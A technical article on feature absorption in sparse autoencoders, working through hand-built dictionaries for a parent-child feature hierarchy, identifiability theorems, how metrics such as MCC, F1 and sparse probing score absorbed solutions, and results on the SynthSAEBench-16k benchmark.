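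The same analysis confirms that the absorbed dictionary is optimal for the running example, even when the decoder can have an offset, which the earlier lower bound left out. When the penalty is small, the best offset is the geometric median of the data, the point with the smallest average distance to all inputs. That point is zero here because 75% of the inputs are zero. The remaining inputs lie on two rays from zero, in the directions of the absorbed dictionary's two columns.

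### What to plant

The next table covers SAEs that have as many latents as there are planted features, reconstruct every input exactly, and use one latent when only one feature fires.

| Planted data | What the activations leave open |
|---|---|
| Strict hierarchy, all strengths 1, parent sometimes alone | Child's column can be c + δp for any δ up to 1 |
| The same, but a/b varies and never falls below r | Child's column can be c + δp for any δ up to r |
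| Parent never alone, strengths in a fixed ratio | Parent's direction can be anything |
| Strict hierarchy, independent strengths down to zero | Child's column can be c or lean away from p |
| The same, with orthogonal directions required | Nothing |
| Child sometimes alone | Nothing |

The four-feature toy model of Chanin and colleagues has a strict hierarchy and every strength set to 1, so it belongs in the first row. It shows which solution the training objective favors, but the planted answer is not the only one that fits its activations.

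A tester who wants a strict hierarchy with a unique answer should plant orthogonal directions, draw the strengths of parent and child independently, let the parent's strength fall close to zero, and include some inputs where the parent fires alone. This makes the parent less natural, since a feature like "starts with S" is either present or absent. Letting the child fire alone on some inputs also makes the answer unique, even at constant strengths, but then the hierarchy is no longer strict. Both designs ensure that the absorbed dictionary has a measurable reconstruction error, but neither prevents absorption, because the sparsity penalty still favours some of it.

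### What the uniqueness theorems assume

Mathematicians studied the uniqueness of sparse dictionaries long before SAEs. Song and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, summarise the usual requirements as coefficients diverse enough to span the full space of possibilities and a dictionary with suitable structure. One structural condition concerns the spark, the size of the smallest set of linearly dependent columns. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) states that if the spark exceeds 2m, no input has two different codes with at most m active latents each. The planted and absorbed dictionaries both meet this condition, because p and c are linearly independent and so are p and p + c. Each dictionary therefore assigns one code to every input, but the rule doesn't show which dictionary is correct. A hierarchy fails the other requirement, because its coefficients aren't diverse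 enough.

The theorems in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* make that requirement explicit. Peng and colleagues assume that a model's representations are built from M "atomic" features, with at most K active at a time. Their first theorem states that no other exact dictionary can have fewer active latents, and that a smaller dictionary must use at least twice as many on some input. The theorem doesn't cover the running example, in which the absorbed dictionary has the same number of latents as the planted one but at most one active at a time instead of two. It applies only if every combination of K features occurs, with strengths that don't all fall into a few lower-dimensional subspaces. A strict hierarchy violates the first condition whenever K is smaller than M, because some combinations include the child without the parent, and constant strengths violate the second.

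The intuition behind the theorem fails at the same point. Peng and colleagues imagine someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". To mention a tree without a sidewalk, that person would have to say "nosidewalk sidewalktree", so separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more efficient. But in a strict hierarchy, where sidewalks never occur without trees, "tree" and "sidewalktree" are enough to describe every scene with one word, and nobody needs "sidewalk".

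Their second theorem covers SAEs that have too few latents and reconstruct their inputs only approximately. It guarantees recovery of the most common features, provided that for any two features, each sometimes fires without the other. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that hierarchies violate this condition and prove a third theorem for them. It covers families of one parent and two children in which exactly one child is active at a time and the data cover the combinations of strengths well. In this setting, a sufficiently large SAE identifies when the parent and each child fire, but not their directions, because a child's column can still lean away from the parent's.

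This third theorem is compatible with Dorrell's analysis because the two use different objectives. Dorrell includes an L1 penalty, and under that objective a parent and child can't both survive in an optimal dictionary unless their directions are identical. Peng and colleagues minimise reconstruction error alone and allow as many active latents as the planted features need.

Trained SAEs differ in the same way. Dorrell's optimality condition rules out latents that fire only while another is active. He checked 14 million pairs of latents in a standard SAE for GPT-2 small and found no violations. Peng and colleagues extracted 114,762 parent-child pairs from a TopK SAE with 131,072 latents, trained on Google's Gemini text embeddings. Finding no hierarchy among an SAE's latents is therefore weak evidence that the model has none.

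Peng and colleagues also tracked the "starts with a" feature in the Gemini SAEs as the dictionary grew. With 2,048 latents, the general "a" latent fired on only 24% of words starting with "ab", and a separate "ab" latent carried part of the "a" direction. With 131,072 latents, a general latent fired on 95% of those words. The larger SAE could also use 128 active latents per input, while the smaller one could use 32, and the dip in recovery disappeared when the smaller SAEs could also use 128. This is some evidence that the ratio between feature strengths varies in these embeddings. If the ratio were fixed, using the general latent again would not improve reconstruction, even with more active latents available.

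*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) addresses the more modest question of whether two training runs give the same result. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove that they nearly do if reconstruction error is low, columns that fire on similar inputs are not too close to linearly dependent, and the codes are diverse enough. For each latent, diversity requires that two independent inputs can share that latent and no other. A planted child can't satisfy this, since any two inputs that share the child also share the parent. The absorbed latents can satisfy it because they never fire together. If the overall strength varies while the ratio stays fixed, the absorbed code also meets the other diversity condition. The theorem then predicts that runs that learned absorbed codes will agree, but it doesn't guarantee that those codes include the planted features.

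### Agreement between training runs

Nelson and colleagues tested how often runs agree by training SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They paired the latents of two runs by direction, then measured how similar the paired directions were and how often paired latents fired on the same inputs. For TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, a small language model, the average cosine similarity was 0.81, but the overlap in firing (the number of pairs active in both runs divided by the number active in either) was only 0.40. On the vision model DINOv2, the figures were 0.84 and 0.52. Nelson and colleagues report that Song's group had concluded from cosine similarity that TopK dictionaries are stable, whereas Paulo and Belrose (2025) had shown that SAEs with the same dictionary can produce very different codes.

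This kind of disagreement doesn't show that several answers are equally correct. Nelson and colleagues also planted 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, with no hierarchy. Standard TopK runs agreed even less on this data, with a cosine similarity of 0.61 and an overlap of 0.11. The planted strengths could be negative, which standard latents can't represent. Both measures rose above 0.99 when the SAE allowed negative activations, discouraged overlap between columns and used a more powerful encoder, so the data did have a recoverable answer. On Pythia, however, the overlap was only 0.38 with the same changes, and Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimisation is the main remaining obstacle.

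Agreement between runs also doesn't show that the answer is unique. In the running example, every two-latent run that reaches the minimum of the L1 loss learns the absorbed dictionary, so perfect agreement would be compatible with either generator.

Comparisons across SAE sizes need similar care. Peng and colleagues counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. They found that 73% of the directions in a Gemini SAE with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE they trained, up to 131,072 latents. The figure was 69% for a second embedding model. The absorbed column (p + c)/√2 has a cosine similarity of 0.707 with both p and c, so a child's latent could be absorbed at one size but not at another and still count as the same feature.

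### Is absorption an error?

Chanin and colleagues call absorbed latents "gerrymandered" and the absorbed solution "uninterpretable", but their main objection is that such latents are unreliable detectors. When a "starts with S" latent doesn't fire, a reader has to know every latent that might have fired in its place before concluding that the word doesn't start with S.

The absorbed dictionary could be defended as a legitimate description because it is shorter, but whether it is shorter depends on what one counts. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, argue for counting the bits needed to transmit the activations instead of the number of active latents. They estimate that describing a GPT-2 activation takes about 1,400 bits with an ordinary SAE that uses 65 active latents. It would take about 14,000 bits with a dictionary so large that each input has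 its own latent, because specifying which latent fired takes many more bits.

They also discuss a hierarchy, in which every bird is an animal. The absorbed pair is "bird" and "generic animal". If the code for "bird" is sent only when "animal" is active, the hierarchical description always takes fewer bits than sending the absorbed pair separately. But the absorbed pair has a dependence of its own that a code can exploit, since its two latents never fire together. Applying the entropy formula of Ayonrinde and colleagues to the running example, where the strengths are constant and only the firing pattern needs encoding, gives these average lengths:

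| Dictionary | Code | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | Each latent separately | 1.098 |
| Absorbed | Each latent separately | 1.008 |
| Planted | Child only where the parent fires | 0.992 |
| Absorbed | Parent's latent only where the child's is silent | 0.992 |

The absorbed dictionary gives a shorter description than the planted one if the code treats the latents as independent, and an equally long one if the code uses the dependence between them. Description length therefore supports the absorbed dictionary as a legitimate alternative, but gives no reason to prefer it when the code uses that dependence. Ayonrinde and colleagues also want each latent to be understandable without reference to the others, and the planted dictionary does better on that criterion.

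Another reply is that "S-words other than short" may be a good concept. Under the set-based definition that Zhang and colleagues give in *A Geometric View*, an odd exception is a mismatch with human vocabulary, not a defect in the latent, although they don't use this to defend absorption. That position is reasonable for someone exploring what a model represents, but it is little help to someone who needs a deception detector, because they chose the concept in advance and need the latent to cover all of it.

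A more radical doubt is whether any dictionary is uniquely correct. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against treating an SAE as revealing "the" unique feature basis. Zhang and colleagues raise the same doubt in *HiPACE*, drawing on work by Leask and colleagues (2025) in which independently trained SAEs decomposed the same activations inconsistently. The doubt is justified for a strict hierarchy with a fixed strength ratio, but not for all planted data. If every feature sometimes fires alone, the data can have a unique answer, and an SAE with the planted number of latents that misses it is wrong.

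Both dictionaries correctly describe the activations in the running example, although Nelson and colleagues write that if two SAEs uncover different candidate mechanisms, "they surely cannot both be correct." Only further information about how the model uses those activations, such as its response when an experimenter adds c without p, could count against one of the dictionaries.

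## Compute what each standard metric says about the absorbed dictionary

A tester has to score an SAE even without knowing how the model uses its activations. We can calculate the standard scores by hand for the running example, where the parent is active on 25% of inputs and its child on 5%. Unless a sentence names a trained SAE, the numbers below are calculated from the weights and activations of hand-built dictionaries, not measured in experiments. The calculations use the planted features as the ground truth, as an ordinary benchmark would, except in the final comparison, which uses the alternative generator's mutually exclusive features.

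### Reconstruction and sparsity

Explained variance compares the reconstruction error with the spread of the data:

R² = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / (E‖x‖² − ‖E x‖²)

Here E is the average over inputs, and a score of 1.0 means perfect reconstruction. In the running example, the average squared length of an input is 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30. The average input is 0.25p + 0.05c, which has a squared length of 0.065, so the denominator is 0.235. The planted and absorbed dictionaries both have zero error, so they score 1.0.

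Explained variance does fall when an SAE loses the child. A dictionary with no latent for the child, which returned p for the input p + c, would have an average error of 0.05 and a score of 0.787. The absorbed dictionary would also score lower on test data that broke the hierarchy. If 1% of the test inputs were c alone instead of zero, its score would drop to 0.959, while the planted dictionary's would stay at 1.0. But test data usually comes from the same generator as the training data, which never produces c alone.

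The absorbed dictionary scores better on sparsity because its L0 and L1 are both lower. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report the L0 of the planted features next to that of the SAE, so a reader could take an SAE value below the true one as a warning. However, they also train their SAEs to fixed L0 targets, using a controller to adjust the penalty during training in designs that have a sparsity penalty. An SAE that needs fewer active latents because of absorption can then use the freed latents for other features, which improves reconstruction instead of lowering L0.

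With a tight budget, explained variance ranks the absorbed dictionary above the planted one. In the 12-feature experiment with a budget of two active latents, the planted dictionary has to leave out 0.14 active latents per input on average, and each omission adds a squared error of 1. The variance of the data is 1.70, so the planted dictionary's explained variance is about 0.92. The absorbed dictionary stays within the budget and scores 1.0.

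### Mean correlation coefficient

The usual test of whether an SAE found the planted directions is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). For L latents with decoder columns wⱼ and N features with directions dᵢ, all of length 1, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compute

MCC = (1 / min(L, N)) × Σ |wⱼ · dᵢ|

The sum runs over the one-to-one pairing of latents with features that makes the total largest. (The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds this pairing.) For the absorbed dictionary, the cosine similarities are:

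| | Parent p | Child c |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 1, column p | 1 | 0 |
| Latent 2, column (p + c)/√2 | 0.707 | 0.707 |

The best pairing matches latent 1 to the parent and latent 2 to the child, for an MCC of (1 + 0.707)/2 = 0.854. The opposite pairing would average 0.707/2 = 0.354.

Some testers use these similarities to count recovered features. With a cosine threshold of 0.9, the parent counts as recovered and the child as lost. This is backwards for anyone who wants to use the latents as detectors, because latent 2 fires exactly when the child does, while latent 1 misses a fifth of the parent's inputs. At the threshold of 0.7 that Peng and colleagues used to compare dictionaries of different sizes, both features count as recovered, so the absorption does not show up in the count.

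#### Where the metric comes from

*Position* describes MCC as a common metric in independent component analysis, a family of methods for separating mixed signals. Chanin credits its best-matching form in SAE research to O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt's *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They proved that a standard SAE encoder can't recover every sparse code when there are more features than dimensions. To compare that encoder with more powerful ones, they had to score the activations separately from the dictionary, and they used MCC for both.

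Their formula uses the Pearson correlation, which subtracts each list's average before comparing the lists. That makes sense for activations, but for directions it makes the result depend on the choice of axes. If p and c are two of the axes of a 50-dimensional space, the Pearson correlation between c and p + c is 0.700 instead of 0.707. In a two-dimensional space it would be undefined, because both coordinates of p + c are equal. *Position* avoids this by defining MCC with cosine similarity on decoder columns, which leaves out the score for activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adopted that version.

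This half is more useful for absorption. Latent 1 and the parent have a covariance of 0.20 − 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.15, and the product of their standard deviations is √(0.1875 × 0.16) = 0.173, so their Pearson correlation is 0.866. Latent 2 has a correlation of 1 with the child. A tester could also apply the cosine version to the encoder rows, p − c and c.

| What the tester compares | Parent | Child | MCC |
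|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder columns with feature directions | 1.000 | 0.707 | 0.854 |
| Encoder rows with feature directions | 0.707 | 1.000 | 0.854 |
| Latent activations with feature activations | 0.866 | 1.000 | 0.933 |

The encoder and decoder versions have the same average, but the low value is the child's in the decoder version and the parent's in the encoder version, so an average of 0.854 doesn't show which latent scored low. Chanin and colleagues found their first-letter latents in Gemma 2 by choosing, for each letter, the latent whose encoder row was most similar to a trained classifier.

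#### How strength and dimension change the score

MCC uses only directions, so it is the same whether absorption affects many inputs or few. If the child accounted for 1% of the parent's inputs instead of 20%, the score would still be 0.854. MCC does change with the relative strength of the features. When the parent fires with strength a and the child with strength b, the absorbed column points along a·p + b·c, and its cosine with c is b/√(a² + b²). A parent 1.25 times as strong as the child lowers MCC to 0.812, and a parent 0.8 times as strong raises it to 0.890, although absorption is complete in both cases.

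In a real model the ratio can be much more lopsided. The "short" latent that Chanin and colleagues traced in Gemma 2 had a decoder cosine of 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction of their classifier. It fired about five times as strongly as the main latent normally did, so it supplied about as much of that direction. If the rest of its decoder column were the true direction of "short", at a right angle to "starts with S", its cosine with "short" would be 0.993. The two latents would then have an MCC of 0.996, even though the main latent didn't fire on "short" at all.

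The MCC expected by chance also depends on the number of dimensions. Two random directions in the plane of p and c have an expected MCC of about 0.81, so 0.854 is barely better than chance if that plane is the whole space. In higher dimensions, chance similarities are much smaller. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's 16,384 features lie in a 768-dimensional space, where the average cosine between a feature and its nearest neighbour is about 0.15. A cosine of 0.707 in that space is strong evidence that the latent is related to the feature. Anyone comparing MCC across toy models of different sizes should compute the chance level for each.

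#### Perfect scores for broken dictionaries

Three more hand-built dictionaries show what MCC does not measure. The first is the planted dictionary with its two decoder columns swapped. Its columns are still p and c, so MCC is 1.0. But the decoder now returns c when the input is p. This gives a squared error of 2 on 20% of inputs, and explained variance falls to −0.70.

The second adds to the absorbed dictionary a third latent that has decoder column c and never fires. The activations and reconstructions don't change. The best pairing now matches the child with the dead latent, and MCC rises from 0.854 to 1.0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso count dead latents separately, which would reveal this case. A latent that fired once in a million inputs would have the same effect on MCC, and a smaller test set could miss those firings.

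The third uses the pair p + c and −c, one of the constant-strength alternatives that reconstruct the data exactly. Its second latent fires when the parent is present without the child, and subtracts the unwanted c. MCC takes absolute values, so it counts −c as a perfect match for the child even though this latent fires only when the child is absent. The overall score is again 0.854. *Position* includes the absolute value to allow for features with either sign, which suits its planted data, where strengths can be negative. With a ReLU encoder and features that only add, a reversed direction is a different feature, so a tester can drop the absolute value.

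### Precision, recall and F1

Benchmarks also treat each latent as a detector for a feature. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's firings on which the latent is active. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso count a latent as firing whenever its activation is above zero, and then average each score over all latents.

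In the absorbed dictionary, latent 1 fires on 20% of inputs, always with the parent, so its precision is 1. It misses the 5% of inputs that include the child, so its recall is 0.20/0.25 = 0.8 and its F1 is 0.889. Latent 2 has an F1 of 1 for the child, which makes the average F1 0.944. Unlike the decoder version of MCC, these scores correctly locate the error in the parent's latent and show that it consists of missed firings rather than false alarms.

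F1 also depends on the share s of the parent's inputs that the child absorbs. The parent's recall is 1 − s, and its F1 is 2(1 − s)/(2 − s). A child with a 1% share leaves the parent's F1 at 0.995, and a child with a 90% share reduces it to 0.182. This scale is reasonable for a user who wants a detector that works on most inputs. A score of 0.995 is less reassuring for someone who needs to catch a rare form of deception, because the 1% of inputs that the parent misses could be that form.

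A low recall alone doesn't establish absorption, because a latent with column p and too high a threshold could also miss a fifth of the parent's inputs. But then nothing would replace the missing direction, and explained variance would fall. In the running example, if the parent's latent failed on the child's inputs and the child's latent added only c, the error would average 0.05 and explained variance would again be 0.787. If recall is 0.8 and explained variance is 1.0, another latent must be supplying the parent's direction. This combination is harder to interpret in trained SAEs, which have some error from other sources. Chanin and colleagues examined a "starts with S" latent in Gemma 2 with an F1 of 0.81, and they needed further experiments to show that the "short" latent had taken over on that word.

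### The rule that assigns latents to features

To compute F1, the tester first has to decide which feature each latent should detect. The scores above gave latent 2 to the child. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use one-to-one matching for MCC but a different rule for precision, recall and F1. Each latent goes to the feature with the most similar direction, whether or not another latent already has that feature:

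i*(j) = the feature i with the largest |wⱼ · dᵢ|

They use the same rule to compute feature uniqueness, the number of different features that have at least one latent, divided by the number of latents.

Latent 2 has the same cosine, 0.707, with both p and c, so this rule produces a tie. If we assign it to the parent, its precision is 1, because the parent is present whenever the latent fires, but its recall is 0.05/0.25 = 0.2.

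| Latent 2 goes to | Its precision | Its recall | Its F1 | Average F1 | Uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.944 | 1.0 |
| Parent | 1 | 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.611 | 0.5 |

The dictionary is the same in both rows. A rounding error in the eighth decimal place of a decoder column can change the average F1 from 0.944 to 0.611. When the scores are exactly equal, common software takes the first feature in the list, so the result depends on the order in which the tester numbered the features.

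A difference in strength breaks the tie consistently. If the parent is 1.25 times as strong as the child, the absorbed column has a cosine of 0.781 with p and 0.625 with c, and latent 2 is assigned to the parent. In the standard SynthSAEBench data, parents have slightly higher average strength than their children, because average strength falls steadily from 5.0 for the first feature to 4.0 for the last and parents come before their children in the list. A fully absorbed column would therefore tend to lie a little closer to the parent, while partial absorption would move it back towards the child.

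The second row of the table describes the failure poorly. It counts the child's perfect detector as a bad parent detector, and because the score averages over latents, it leaves out the child. The low uniqueness score does reflect a real change, since two latents now contain the parent's direction. A tester could take it as a sign of absorption, but two ordinary duplicates of the parent's latent would also give 0.5.

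In this example, one-to-one matching by direction would assign latent 2 to the child at any ratio of strengths, because latent 1 matches the parent better. Matching by activation would do the same, because latent 2 has a correlation of 1 with the child's activations and only 0.40 with the parent's. Chanin's audit describes the F1 rule as a match to the "best-correlated" feature, which could refer to either directions or activations, and the two readings can lead to different scores here. A benchmark that reports F1 needs to specify its matching rule precisely enough for others to reproduce it.

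### Partial absorption

F1 also misses weakened activations, because it counts any activation above zero as firing. At δ = 0.5, the parent's latent fires at 1 when the parent is alone and at 0.5 when the child is also present. Both count as correct, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 1. The child's latent also has an F1 of 1, so the average F1 is 1.

Absorption does lower MCC. The child's column is c + 0.5p, which has a cosine of 1/√1.25 = 0.894 with c, so MCC is 0.947. MCC computed on activations falls less, to 0.984.

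| δ | MCC, decoder columns | MCC, activations | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.947 | 0.984 | 1.000 |
| 0.99 | 0.855 | 0.934 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.854 | 0.933 | 0.944 |

At δ = 0.99, the parent's latent fires at 0.01 on the child's inputs. This is too weak to be useful for most purposes, but F1 still counts it as a success, and the score falls abruptly when the activation reaches zero. F1 would also mostly miss the partial absorption that Chanin and colleagues found in a trained toy SAE. In that SAE, δ was about 0.78, which corresponds to an MCC of 0.894, but the parent's latent still fired weakly when both features were at full strength.

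A higher firing threshold reveals the problem. If the tester counts only activations above 0.6, the parent's recall at δ = 0.5 drops to 0.8, as it would under full absorption. But the right threshold depends on how strongly the latent normally fires and how much the feature's strength varies. If the parent sometimes fires at half strength by itself, a tester using the same threshold would count a faithful weak activation as a miss. A more direct test is to compare the latent's average activation with and without the child at the same parent strength, which is easy to do with planted data.

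### When several children absorb the same parent

Parents in real hierarchies usually have more than one child, and SynthSAEBench gives each parent four mutually exclusive children. Suppose the parent still fires on 25% of inputs and each of its four children fires on 5%. The parent then fires without a child on only 5% of inputs. If all four children absorb the parent, the parent's latent fires only on that 5%.

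The parent's recall falls to 0.2 and its F1 to 0.333. A latent labelled "starts with S" would miss four out of five S-words. But each child's latent still has an F1 of 1, so the mean F1 over the five latents is (0.333 + 4)/5 = 0.867. MCC is (1 + 4 × 0.707)/5 = 0.766. Explained variance remains 1.0, and L0 falls from 0.45 for the planted dictionary to 0.25, a much larger drop than with one child.

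Spreading the same absorption over more children raises the average F1. With 20 exclusive children, each active on 1% of inputs, the parent's recall is still 0.2, but the average F1 rises to 0.968 while MCC falls to 0.721. As the number of children grows, the average F1 approaches 1 and MCC approaches 0.707. Because parents are general concepts, a broad tree has fewer of them than features below them, so an average over latents gives little weight to failures on parents.

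The matching rule has a larger effect here too. If all four absorbed columns lie slightly closer to the parent than to their own children, the rule matches all five latents to the parent. Each one fires on a fifth of the parent's inputs, so the average F1 is 0.333 instead of 0.867, and uniqueness is 0.2 instead of 1.0. A tester can't tell from these scores alone whether the dictionary contains four perfect child detectors or five poor parent detectors.

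### Sparse probes

The metrics so far require a list of true feature directions. Researchers studying language models don't have one, so they often use k-sparse probing. They choose a labelled concept, select k latents, and train a logistic-regression classifier to predict the label from those latents alone. Chanin and colleagues select the latents by training a classifier on all of them with an L1 penalty and keeping the k with the largest weights. SAEBench, the benchmark suite that Chanin audited, ranks latents with simple per-latent statistics and reports test accuracy for small values of k.

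When the concept is the parent and k = 1, the best choice in the absorbed dictionary is latent 1, which gives an F1 of 0.889. Its accuracy is 0.95 on the natural mix of inputs and 0.90 on a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative examples. With k = 2, the classifier can predict the parent whenever either latent fires, which gives an F1 and accuracy of 1.0. The planted dictionary scores 1.0 at both settings, so the probe distinguishes the two dictionaries at k = 1 but not at k = 2.

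The two absorbed latents together contain all the information about the parent, so the hidden gap isn't a flaw in the probe. But a high score at k = 2 doesn't mean that either latent is a reliable detector on its own. In the four-child example, the gap disappears only when the probe uses all five latents, with F1 rising from 0.333 at k = 1 to 0.571, 0.750, 0.889 and 1.0. At larger k, probes may not separate good and bad dictionaries at all. Chanin found accuracies above 0.99 at k = 16 for almost every trained SAE in his synthetic tests.

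Chanin and colleagues use the same improvement from k = 1 to k = 2 to detect feature splitting, with a threshold of 0.03 in F1. In the running example, the increase is 0.111, so their rule would classify the child's latent as part of a benign split, leaving no missed inputs for their absorption rate to count. For a child with a share s of the parent's inputs, the increase is s/(2 − s), which exceeds 0.03 when s is above about 5.8%. A single word probably makes up a much smaller share of all words with the same first letter, so the rule is sensible for their language-model data. In a planted hierarchy with a few common children, the rule would classify the same mechanism as splitting or absorption depending on how often the child fires.

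Probes also ignore the decoder. Chanin tested this on an SAE for Gemma 2 by shuffling its decoder directions among the latents. Five-latent probes had an accuracy of 0.858 before the shuffle and 0.857 after it, a difference well within the noise between repeated runs. Probes on an SAE with random weights and about the same L0 still reached 0.744. Sparse probing and the decoder version of MCC therefore test separate halves of the SAE, and absorption changes both. Someone who uses only one can't check whether the missing parent activation and the extra parent direction belong to the same pair of latents.

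### Reverse the roles of the two dictionaries

All these penalties depend on the tester having planted p and c as separate features. Under the alternative generator, whose two exclusive features have directions p and (p + c)/√2, the absorbed dictionary would score perfectly and the planted one would lose points.

The MCC of the planted dictionary against these features is again 0.854. Its first column matches p exactly, and its second column, c, has a cosine of 0.707 with (p + c)/√2. The value is the same because swapping the two sets of directions doesn't change the MCC. For the same reason, if one training run learned the planted dictionary and another learned the absorbed one, the consistency score that *Position* proposes would also be 0.854. *Position*'s definition of equivalent dictionaries allows reordered or rescaled columns, but not a different division of the same data into features.

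F1 reverses in the same way, except that the errors are false alarms instead of missed firings. The planted latent for p fires on 25% of inputs, but the alternative feature is present on only 20%, so recall is 1 and precision is 0.8.

| | Scored against parent and child | Scored against the exclusive features |
|---|---|---|
| Planted dictionary: MCC | 1.0 | 0.854 |
| Planted dictionary: latent 1 precision, recall | 1.0, 1.0 | 0.8, 1.0 |
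| Planted dictionary: average F1 | 1.0 | 0.944 |
| Absorbed dictionary: MCC | 0.854 | 1.0 |
| Absorbed dictionary: latent 1 precision, recall | 1.0, 0.8 | 1.0, 1.0 |
| Absorbed dictionary: average F1 | 0.944 or 0.611 | 1.0 |

The only asymmetry comes from the matching rule. The planted column c has a cosine of 0 with p and 0.707 with (p + c)/√2, so there is no tie and the planted dictionary never gets the lower F1 of 0.611. A benchmark with best-match scoring can therefore penalise the absorbed dictionary more for differing from the planted list than it would penalise the planted dictionary for differing from the absorbed list.

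Sparse probing requires a concept rather than a list of directions, and the choice of concept has the same effect. If the label is "starts with S", the absorbed dictionary has an F1 of 0.889 at k = 1 and the planted dictionary has 1.0. If the label is "starts with S but isn't 'short'", the absorbed dictionary has 1.0 and the planted dictionary has 0.889.

### The scores side by side

In the next table, the planted dictionary scores 1.0 on every row except L0 and L1, where its values appear in brackets. All scores treat the parent and child as the true features. Where two values appear, the first is computed with each absorbed latent assigned to its child, and the second with it assigned to the parent.

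| Metric | One child, full absorption | One child, δ = 0.5 | Four children, full absorption | Verdict on full absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | No sign of it |
| L0 | 0.25 (0.30) | 0.30 (0.30) | 0.25 (0.45) | Better than planted |
| L1, columns of length 1 | 0.271 (0.30) | 0.281 (0.30) | 0.333 (0.45) | Better than planted |
| MCC, decoder columns | 0.854 | 0.947 | 0.766 | Worse, with the low value on the child |
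| Share of features with cosine of at least 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Parent recovered, children lost |
| MCC, activations | 0.933 | 0.984 | 0.879 | Worse, with the low value on the parent |
| Recall of the parent's latent | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | Shows the missed inputs directly |
| Average F1 | 0.944 or 0.611 | 1.0 | 0.867 or 0.333 | Worse, by an amount that depends on matching |
| Uniqueness | 1.0 or 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 or 0.2 | Perfect or poor, depending on matching |
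| F1 of a one-latent probe for the parent | 0.889 | 1.0 | 0.333 | Worse |
| F1 of a two-latent probe for the parent | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.571 | No sign of it with one child |

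## Read aggregate scores on a large synthetic benchmark

Each point lost in the hand-built dictionaries can be traced to a particular latent, but a benchmark score averages over thousands of latents and can fall for reasons other than absorption. The largest standard test with planted hierarchies is SynthSAEBench-16k, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso released in February 2026.

### What the benchmark plants

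The dataset has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Of these, 10,880 belong to 128 trees. Each tree has three levels below the root, and every feature above the lowest level has four children, which gives 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 features per tree. The other 5,504 belong to no tree.

Siblings never fire together, and a child's strength rises and falls with its parent's. Target firing rates decline from 40% for the first feature to 0.05% for the last, and an average input has 34 active features. Features across the whole list have weak random correlations with one another. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the feature directions overlap about as much as those of a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

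They recommend training SAEs with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because they expect language models to have more features than any SAE has latents. Most of the planted features therefore can't have a latent of their own.

### How close the data come to exact equivalence

An absorbed dictionary reproduces a hierarchy exactly when the ratio of the parent's strength to the child's is fixed and siblings never fire together. In the benchmark, siblings never fire together and the ratio is nearly fixed. The estimates below are calculations from the published settings, not results from the paper.

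The generator draws a strength b for the child and multiplies it by a/μ, where a is the parent's strength on that input and μ is the parent's average strength. The ratio of the parent's strength to the child's is then a ÷ (ab/μ) = μ/b, which varies only with the child's draw b.

That draw has an average between 4 and 5 and a typical standard deviation of about 0.58, or 12 to 15% of the average. If a child has the same average strength as its parent, the decoder column could absorb about 80% of the parent and overshoot on only about 2% of the child's inputs. About one child in ten has a standard deviation below 0.1, which makes its ratio almost constant.

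Parents also seldom fire without a child. An active tree can have at most four active features, one per level, because siblings exclude each other. If the target rates follow the published power law, rescaled linearly to fit its two limits, an average input has 8.2 active trees and 4.5 active features outside them. This leaves 29.5 of the 34 active features for the trees, or 3.6 per active tree. A parent therefore fires with one of its children roughly nine times in ten. If all four children completely absorbed the parent, its latent would fire on only about a tenth of the inputs where it should.

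| Design choice | Effect on equivalence |
|---|---|
| Siblings exclude each other | Closer: every child can absorb the parent without adding it twice |
| Child's strength scales with the parent's | Closer: the parent's variation drops out of the ratio |
| Parent rarely fires alone | Closer: few inputs show the parent's direction by itself |
| Child's strength also varies on its own | Further away: full absorption causes some error |
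| SAE has 4,096 latents | Neither complete dictionary fits |

In an experiment relevant to the fourth row, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised the standard deviation of every feature's strength from 0.5 to 10. MCC improved and F1 fell for all the SAEs. MCC would be expected to improve if extra variation made absorption less advantageous, but their explanation is that strong firings make a feature's direction easier to find, while weak ones are hard to tell from interference. That would also apply to features without a hierarchy, so the result doesn't show whether absorption decreased.

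### What the trained SAEs scored

The main experiment compared five SAE designs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five training runs at each setting. The designs were standard L1, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and matching pursuit. JumpReLU sets a latent to zero when it falls below a learned threshold. Matryoshka SAEs must also reconstruct the input from small subsets of their latents, and matching pursuit SAEs choose their active latents one at a time.

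Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1, despite poor reconstruction. Matching pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but did poorly on MCC and F1. The highest F1 for any SAE was about 0.88, while logistic-regression probes, trained with labels on the 4,096 most frequent features, averaged 0.974.

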